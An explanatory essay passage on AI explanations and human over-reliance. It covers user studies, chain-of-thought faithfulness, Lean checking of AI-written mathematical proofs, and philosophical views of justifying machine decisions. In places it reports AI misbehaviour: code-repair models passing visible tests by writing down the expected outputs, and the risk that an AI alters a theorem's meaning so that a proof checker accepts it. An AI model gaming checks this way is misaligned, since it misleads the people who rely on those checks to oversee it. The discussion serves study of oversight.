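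The researchers used four versions of the model, which used either two facts about an apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and had either visible or hidden weights. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment where the predictions differed. Any difference in how the groups behaved on the other apartments must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

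In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The researchers measured

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own price estimate|

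As the researchers expected, people who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions, an ability close to simulatability. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight inputs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this didn't show in their estimates.

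The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the model's weights could work this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. On the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, the groups deviated from the model by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the real price. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with any version of the model.

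The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results. In both experiments, people given the clear eight-input model did worst at guessing its predictions, following it and estimating prices.

#### Did the numbers distract people?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

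weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. By this measure, the clear model with two inputs influenced people no more than the black box with eight. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its large errors.

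Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the difference. A display full of numbers may have kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd. People with the clear model had also just written down an accurate guess of its inflated prediction, which may have raised their own estimates. In the third experiment, participants had looked at each apartment without seeing the weights, and the figure they saw when revising their estimate was their own original one.

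The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Half the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so writing down a guess first cannot have been the whole cause. With the warning, there was no significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

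This fits the idea that the extra numbers distracted people, but it doesn't prove it. The warning showed people exactly what they had missed, so it might have closed the gap whatever the cause. Flagging unusual cases automatically may still be a simple remedy. The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone requests them.

The participants were members of the public working with one linear model, and an experienced loan officer might notice an odd file even when it is surrounded by numbers. The researchers also relied on transparency when they designed the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing the large weight in the formula, much as doctors found the asthma rule by reading the pneumonia model. Being able to read a model may help people who inspect it before use more than people who use it to decide many cases under time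 pressure.

### Highlighted words and expert arguments

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of individual predictions. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, with 84% correct on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. They also paid a bonus for scoring over 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying the model.

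One group saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence, such as 62.7%. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that favoured the recommended answer, and sometimes also those that favoured the alternative. Some highlights came from LIME and others from a human expert. For the logic questions, an expert wrote a short argument for the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong.

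On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the model's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, which was complementary performance, meaning higher accuracy than either people or the model achieved alone. When LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were added, accuracy was 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

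Two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figures. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the second row of the invented table. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on book reviews, so participants learned to rely on it less.

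They also tried highlighting both sides only when the model was unsure, which made people less inclined to follow doubtful recommendations but didn't significantly raise their accuracy. Someone who distrusts an answer still has to find a better one. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of people who got the expert's version of these highlights called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. So the bank couldn't learn whether to keep the explanations by asking its officers whether they like them.

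An explanation may have this persuasive effect even if its content is poor. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations raised trust in a machine's advice regardless of the explanations' quality, much as people at the photocopier granted a small favour when given an empty reason.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, so an explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do won't make checking more worthwhile. For example, a machine that estimates the calories in a photographed meal might list the calories in each ingredient as an explanation, but checking the list is about as hard as estimating the total.

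One experiment tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. A small maze is easy enough to solve without help, but in a large one, following a coloured line and looking for walls takes far less effort than searching for a way out.

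Other participants got the same route in words, as a long series of "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a further test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent.

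These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the researchers made sure that the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible error. Real explanations of wrong answers often contain no such error. For example, a bank's model can refuse a good applicant and give sensible reasons for doing so.

Fok and Weld propose that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people verify the answer. They compare two cases in which a machine explains its answer by highlighting text. In one, it answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the other, it calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will accept the wrong answer.

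Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies to support the rule that explanations help only when they let people verify the machine's answer. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with explanations did not outperform both the unaided person and the machine. In three more, the explanation did not allow verification, and people outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and people outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but five successes is a small number, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as allowing verification.

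A small change in the question can determine whether an explanation lets people check the answer. If the question is whether a maze has any route to the exit, a valid path proves that it does. An invalid path shows only that this route fails, and another may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them is of little help, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three. Loan decisions are even harder to check, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will repay over the next five years. A loan officer can verify that a late payment is in the file, which would catch some errors but not an excessive penalty for that payment.

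Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's explanation, for instance by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more of the machine's correct advice. The participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Longer answers, sources and contradictions

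Language models explain almost every answer, often in several paragraphs when one sentence would be enough. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, 301 participants read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were hard trivia or came from fields in which most participants had no expertise, so participants had to judge mainly by the explanation.

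The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see. The comparison separates two mistakes. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right.

| Average confidence | In right answers | In wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 65% | 35% |
| Reader | 82% | 78% |

The reader's average confidence in the model's answers is 80%, so she overestimates its accuracy by 30 points. She can also hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, although the model's own confidence differs a lot between them. A general warning that the model makes mistakes might bring her average down to 50%, but she still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

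Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and were worse than the models' own confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to open with wording that matched the model's confidence, including expressions of doubt when confidence was low, people overestimated accuracy less and came closer to the models' confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones.

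The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Current models would get more of these questions right, so readers might overestimate their accuracy by less. The effect of length would remain, because it came from how people read.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is a study of which features of an answer affect whether people rely on it. The researchers first asked people to think aloud while using a language model, then ran a controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Clickable sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. This is consistent with the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check, since readers can check an answer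 against its source.

People were also less likely to over-rely on a model when they noticed inconsistencies in its explanation. For example, a model might write that an applicant has no debts and later subtract her debt repayments from her income. An officer can notice this contradiction without knowing the right answer. But this doesn't protect the officer against wrong answers with consistent explanations.

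### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A person who reads a chain of thought might hope to find the step the answer depended on and check it carefully. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps mattered.

The researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest of the reasoning before a later target sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted sentence. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so only the deletion could cause a change.

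Each of 80 people then answered 50 questions. They saw the reasoning up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

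Agreement between readers was not much better evidence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. That sentence was correct 40% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 42% according to its abstract. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% for Qwen3, which is below chance.

One question helps explain the low scores. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious earlier sentence that repeats these facts. The model could still read the distance in the problem, so it didn't need the repetition. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, it went on to something else.

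The test measures whether a later sentence changes, not whether the answer does, and the models got all of these problems right. So a reader can understand the arithmetic perfectly and still fail. The result is good evidence that people can't predict how one sentence of a chain of thought leads to the next, but weaker evidence that they would misjudge which facts an answer depended on.

#### Measuring a step by what it does to the answer

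Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer. They borrowed a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

advantage of a step = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

They estimated the probability that the model would reach its original answer from before and after each step by having it continue 50 times from each point. For example, if 26 of 50 continuations from before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of 50 from after it do, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

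In one geometry problem, a model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This changed nothing. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it had found a sign error. The two remarks look so similar that a reader would have little reason to treat them differently.

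About 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote outside its longer "thinking" mode were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text, and scored these judges from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not have reached 1, because the advantages were themselves estimates, so the researchers calculated a realistic ceiling of roughly 0.6. The best judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on responses to problems of the kind used in training, and about a sixth on a separate set of competition problems.

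Training models on examples of consequential steps helped them find such steps, but mainly where the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in responses with right answers. The higher figure may overstate the models' ability, because the consequential step in a wrong response was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to find.

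Du and colleagues applied the same measure to a hint test, in which they gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about people's behaviour and asked whether the person was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when it was given a hint that the person was not in the wrong. With the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and the answer was usually close to certain before the model had written anything.

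The model may still have used its reasoning in the other 85%, because a necessary step can have an advantage of zero. If a model multiplies 3 by 60 at some point in nearly every continuation of an easy problem, writing the calculation down now doesn't change its chance of reaching the answer.

This also limits what the bank could learn by applying the method to its own model. Suppose a refusal contains a sentence about the applicant's postcode. The bank could continue the reasoning 50 times from just before that sentence and 50 times from just after it. If the model refuses her equally often in both sets, the sentence itself made little difference. But the postcode may still have caused the refusal, because the model could be using the postcode from the application every time, whether or not its reasoning mentions it.

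## When is a checkable justification enough, whatever produced the decision?

A mathematician who receives a valid proof can accept the theorem without knowing how anyone thought of it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the way a person arrives at a claim, which he called the context of discovery, from the case they can make for it, which he called the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. The evidence for the ring came from chemistry that he and others did, not from the dream, and it would be just as good if he had got the idea from a colleague.

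On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 justifies its answer to 36 + 59, even though the model added the numbers in another way. Most machine decisions are harder to check than a sum, so it matters how much a check can establish and what happens when there is no check.

### What a proof checker secures

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had said of similar work that AI generated the mathematical arguments and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness, so people vouched for the justification of what a machine had discovered.

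According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October release included summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true and can check the proof. But checking can be very hard. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the case of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations, and after years of work the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

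Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

Many of the October manuscripts came without a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a Lean formalisation at about 42%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 14 more that needed repairs,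 which they consider normal for work at this level. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

When Lean accepts a proof, readers can be very confident that the formal statement follows from the definitions. They still have to check whether that statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. "a − b is never less than zero" is therefore a theorem about natural numbers in Lean, although it is false for ordinary subtraction.

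A related problem affected the October release. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post by the Xena Project, a blog about formalising mathematics, which looked at 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. The post points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Even so, a reader who saw only that a manuscript had Lean code could easily think a computer had checked more than it had.

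The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI proof, released in September, about the equations that describe fluid flow. They report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is justified, but people who read the written proof to learn why the theorem is true are studying an argument that Lean did not check.

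Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no program could resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. They rate this task as harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop, the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This limits the automatic translation of all texts, but a mathematician can still check one particular statement. One of the October results, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, has a written proof of 199 pages. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library. To find out whether the theorem is true, an expert can therefore concentrate on those nine lines and the definitions behind them, and let the computer check the rest.

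A checkable proof doesn't help people who cannot see it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The proof may be correct, but everyone else has only the company's word and the model's past results to go on.

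### Having good reasons and deciding because of them

Philosophers distinguish two senses in which a belief can be justified. A belief has *propositional* justification if the person has good reasons for it, whether or not she uses them. It has *doxastic* justification if she also holds the belief because of those reasons. Suppose a juror hears strong fingerprint evidence but votes to convict because of the defendant's neck tattoo. Her verdict has propositional justification because the evidence supports it, but it lacks doxastic justification because she based it on the tattoo.

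The fingerprints are enough to defend this verdict. But anyone who wants to predict her next verdict has to know about the tattoo, since she might convict another tattooed defendant without evidence.

Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse people whose loan repayments would exceed 40% of their income, but its model has learned to refuse everyone from a certain postcode. This year 100 people from that postcode apply, and 90 of them would exceed the limit. For each of these 90, a text generator can write a true justification that cites the applicant's income and the repayments. Anyone can check the figures, but none of the justifications would reveal that the model used the postcode.

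If an auditor checks five of the 100 refusals at random, there is a 58% chance that all five will be justified. If better-paid people moved into the area and only 40 of next year's 100 applicants exceeded the limit, the model would wrongly refuse the other 60, and the auditor would have had no warning from last year's justifications.

An auditor who checked every refusal would catch the errors in both years without learning about the postcode. So a checkable justification can be enough to show that a refusal follows the policy, if somebody checks it. For the refusals that nobody checks, people need to know what the model bases its decisions on, or at least have other evidence that it is reliable.

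Checking every refusal can still miss unequal treatment. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two postcodes would exceed the limit, and the bank refuses 90 from one and 40 from the other. All 130 refusals follow the policy, so they would pass the check. The auditor would find the problem only by looking at the 70 people the bank approved in breach of its policy, 60 of whom live in the favoured postcode.

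### How much a rationale adds, and how much a check adds

A convincing rationale and a passed check can both be evidence that an answer is right, but one may be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 80% of them are right. It produces a convincing rationale for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A check is also available, which 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones pass.

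| What the reader knows | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system's record | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The rationale is convincing | 760 | 170 | 82% |
| The rationale is not convincing | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| The answer passed the check | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| The answer failed the check | 40 | 180 | 18% |

The rationale and the check do equally well on right answers. They differ only on wrong answers, of which 170 have a convincing rationale and 20 pass the check. A convincing rationale multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 95/85, or about 1.1, while passing the check multiplies them by 95/10, or 9.5. An unconvincing rationale is more useful than a convincing one, because it lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 57%, but readers would see one in only 70 of the 1,000 cases.

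A rationale can still help indirectly by telling people what to check. This fits the finding that explanations that make checking easier help people catch a machine's mistakes.

A check also becomes weaker if the system can keep trying until it passes. Suppose that on each of the 200 questions it gets wrong, the system can submit up to ten different wrong answers, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, so the system passes with a wrong answer on about 130 questions instead of 20. Even if all 800 right answers pass, the chance that an answer that passes is right falls from 97% to 800/930, or 86%. Training a system to pass a check can have a similar effect, as when the code-repair models learned to pass visible tests by writing down the expected outputs.

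Lean withstands repeated attempts much better, because a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing however many times a model tries. The translation into Lean is more vulnerable. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI could easily change the meaning of an argument to produce code that Lean accepts. A model that cannot prove the intended theorem might, after enough attempts, prove a slightly different one. Anyone relying on the result therefore has to make sure that the model didn't choose the formal statement, or read that statement carefully.

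### Trusting a record

Many decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, and the best available evidence is how often the system has been right before. Reliabilists in epistemology hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina.

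Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. People can still have grounds to trust its results, from four sources:

- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and matches observations
- tests of whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
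- the past successes and failures of similar simulations
- the judgement of experts who build and use them

London (2019) made a related argument about medicine, where doctors often rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) builds on it with the example of paracetamol. Scientists still don't completely understand how the drug relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades. In general, Babic and colleagues argue, people trust medicines because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. If people came to believe that the regulator did not care about patients' safety, they would no longer trust its approval.

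They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent formula that allocates donated organs sensibly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who reads this formula will trust it less. The example works, but it also shows that transparency can help people find flaws, since a reader could spot the rule about cars in a minute, whereas so few patients drive red sports cars that the formula's record might never reveal it.

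A model's overall record can be weak evidence of how well it handles rare kinds of cases. Suppose the bank's model was right about 95% of 10,000 past applicants, including all ten who had recently returned from working abroad. A model that is wrong about 26% of such people would still get all ten right about one time in 20. So the bank knows very little about how accurate the model is for an applicant who has just come home, even though it knows a lot about the model's overall accuracy.

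It may not be clear which record applies. If the model is right about 80% of self-employed people and 97% of homeowners, a self-employed homeowner can't tell from those figures how much to trust it. The bank could check the model's record on self-employed homeowners, but it could also narrow the group by her age and town, and each added detail leaves fewer people to count. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is a standard objection to reliabilism.

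Conditions can also change. A paracetamol tablet will contain the same molecule next year, and human bodies will respond to it in much the same way. But borrowers change their behaviour, and a recession can make a good record out of date within months. Even in mathematics, a success rate depends heavily on the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model produced claimed solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would give people a better idea of what it can and can't do.

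Another objection is that a good track record may not be a fair reason to act against an individual. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. A spectator picked at random has a 50.1% chance of not having paid, but it seems wrong for a court to make him pay damages on that basis alone. Raising the figure to 95% doesn't obviously remove the unease, because the court would still have no evidence about what this particular man did. A reliabilist can reply that all evidence is uncertain and that a court which ignores good statistics will make more mistakes. This reply is strong when the only aim is to be right as often as possible, but weaker when the person could produce a ticket if asked. For the same reason, the bank should give the applicant a chance to correct her file before it relies on the model's track record.

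### Justifiability instead of explainability

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think the demand for explanations is mostly a mistake. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he fears he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This motivating reason explains why he did it, but he lacked a good normative reason because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

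Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide something like a machine's motivating reasons, but some critics think these methods usually fail to do so. These critics propose that people affected by important decisions should have a right to normative reasons instead. They consider a system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms that people can expect from its use. They don't want a language model to generate this justification, because they think people should be the ones to choose between moral principles.

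Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to healthy black patients in their twenties. A black patient called Tom is in 57th place. Nobody has to look inside the algorithm to see that this queue is very hard to defend, and a list of the factors that lowered Tom's score wouldn't make it better. The example supports the view that people should examine outcomes directly.

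But they also allow that a fair process, such as a random draw, might justify an unequal outcome. To use that defence, the hospital has to show that the queue really came from a random draw. (That would be hard to believe here, since a random draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts.) So whenever a justification appeals to the process, somebody has to know at least that the process was as claimed.

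Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with appeal courts. An American appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't try to work out what really motivated her. They allow an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. They call this case extreme, but it seems to show that causes matter whenever they would disqualify the decision-maker, even if the written opinion is faultless. A lending model that relies on race would be a similar case, and may be much more common than bribery.

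The comparison is also weak because appeal judges usually accept the facts as the trial court found them, which lets them concentrate on the reasoning. A machine's most doubtful "fact" is often its own prediction. A hospital might defend Tom's place in the queue by saying that other patients would gain more years of life from a transplant. That is a good normative reason if it is true, but the hospital knows it only from a forecast. According to the abstract of *Justifiability and AI*, a justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. The introduction also requires the model to be reliable, which is a much more plausible position.

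### Forecasts about one person

The hardest cases for justifiability come when nobody can check the prediction independently. Babic and his co-authors discuss a neural network, based on one from Stanford University, that predicts whether a patient will die within the next 3 to 12 months. They point out that explaining the calculation wouldn't settle whether doctors should tell the patient, because that depends on her dignity and autonomy. They are right, but she might reasonably also want to know whether the prediction is correct.

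If a model gives a patient a 35% risk of death, her outcome can't show whether that figure was right for her, because 35% is compatible with both death and survival. Researchers can only check whether about 35 of every 100 patients with that forecast die. Two models can pass this test and still give her different risks. Suppose each model divides the same 1,000 patients into 500 with a 35% risk and 500 with a 5% risk, and for each model, 175 patients in the high-risk group and 25 in the low-risk group die. The models have identical records, but if they use different information, one could put her in the high-risk group and the other in the low-risk group.

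Whether this matters depends on what the hospital does with the forecast. Suppose it thinks a conversation about end-of-life wishes is worthwhile for any patient with a risk above 2%. Both models put every patient above that threshold. The hospital can therefore justify offering her the conversation without knowing which model is right about her or how either works.

Suppose a hospice has too few places, and the hospital reserves them for patients whose risk of death is above 30%. One model estimates a patient's risk at 5% and another estimates it at 35%, so she would get a place only if the hospital used the second. The hospital can defend its rule as a policy, since patients above the threshold die more often and need the places more. If it turns her away, it can also show her that her records are accurate and that it applied the rule to everyone. But it can't show her that 5% was the right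 figure for her, because the model that estimated 35% has an equally good record.

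## Should machines be held to a stricter standard of reason-giving than people are?

When people complain that nobody can explain a model's decision, its defenders often reply that nobody can fully explain a loan officer's decision either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, built this reply into an argument about standards. Critics call it the equal-opacity argument, and it goes roughly like this:

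1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones.
2. We nevertheless accept those reasons as good enough.
3. A machine that takes over a person's job should meet the standard that applied to the person.
4. So reasons given after the fact should be good enough for machines too.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, and object only to the idea that the explanation should describe a system's internal workings. They criticise a House of Lords committee for saying in 2018 that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. They reply that judges don't meet this standard. A judge may be wrong about why she decided as she did, and appeal courts seldom overturn her view of whether a witness was credible. In a later paper, Zerilli imagines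 a council that bans tall buildings. A sentence or two about the majority's reasons would be much more useful to residents than brain scans of the councillors.

This argument is persuasive about brain scans, but its premises are weaker than they look. The first premise is true of some decisions, though people can be fairly accurate about factors they were paying attention to. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* restates the argument in two steps: opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second step. It does seem weak, because if two witnesses are equally unreliable, the sensible response may be to check both.

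Zerilli treats the third premise as a default that special features of a machine can override. He proposes comparing machines with human decision-makers by how well their explanations let people predict their behaviour, and says machines should do at least as well. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons do this, but sees no basis for thinking machines would do worse.

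Later measurements suggest that requiring machine explanations to be no worse than people's could be a demanding standard. When people chose between homes, their reports of what mattered correlated more closely with the weights they actually gave each factor than SHAP's rankings did with the inputs' effects on predicted house prices or wine quality. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things, but it gives no reason to assume that machine explanations are already as accurate as human ones.

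### One model, many decisions

Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. For parole decisions, they want regular independent reviews of the decision-maker's performance. For film recommendations, an initial certificate may be enough. They answer the objection that one algorithm can rule over millions of people by pointing out that a supreme court also does.

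This is fair, but a widely used model can raise the stakes in a way that a loan officer cannot. Suppose an applicant tries ten lenders, each with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing her. If ten officers make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them refuse her is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If all ten lenders use the same model, with the same data and cutoff, it is 10%. So even if the same stakes-based standard applied to people and machines, it would require more from the shared model than from any one officer.

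Zerilli and colleagues also allow an exception for machines that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators would probably be justified in holding such machines to a higher standard to get the best performance from them. Zerilli and colleagues don't extend this exception to explanations, because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

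### Living up to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people sometimes misstate the causes of their decisions, but argues that giving a reason can change what they do next, a process philosophers call mindshaping. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he irritated her, and sincerely says that the problem was his short job history. If she approves someone with an equally short history next week, her colleagues may call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she starts paying attention to job histories, so the reason she gave, though false of her first decision, becomes true of later ones.

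Some experimental evidence suggests that giving reasons for a view can help it persist. In one choice-blindness study that Peters cites, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the opposite view as their own, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

A method such as LIME does not change the model it explains. In Peters's example, a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation lists age because the two are correlated in the records. The system will keep using ethnicity until a programmer intervenes. Forcing the system to follow the simpler explanation would also remove the complexity that was supposed to make it accurate.

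The argument shows a real difference, but that difference helps future applicants more than the man who irritated the officer. She refused him for a bad reason, and her later consistency doesn't change that. Mindshaping could also make things worse, since an officer who invents a bad rule may start to apply it.

Because people are rarely accused of inconsistency, Peters infers that they usually keep to their stated reasons. This is weak evidence in lending, where applicants never see each other's files. A bank can check its model much more thoroughly. If it tells applicants that it refused them because they had been in their job for less than two years, it can run 10,000 past files through the model, change only the years in the job, and see how often the decision changes. Although the model makes no commitment to the stated reasons, the bank can commit to them on its behalf and correct the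 notices or the model when they don't match.

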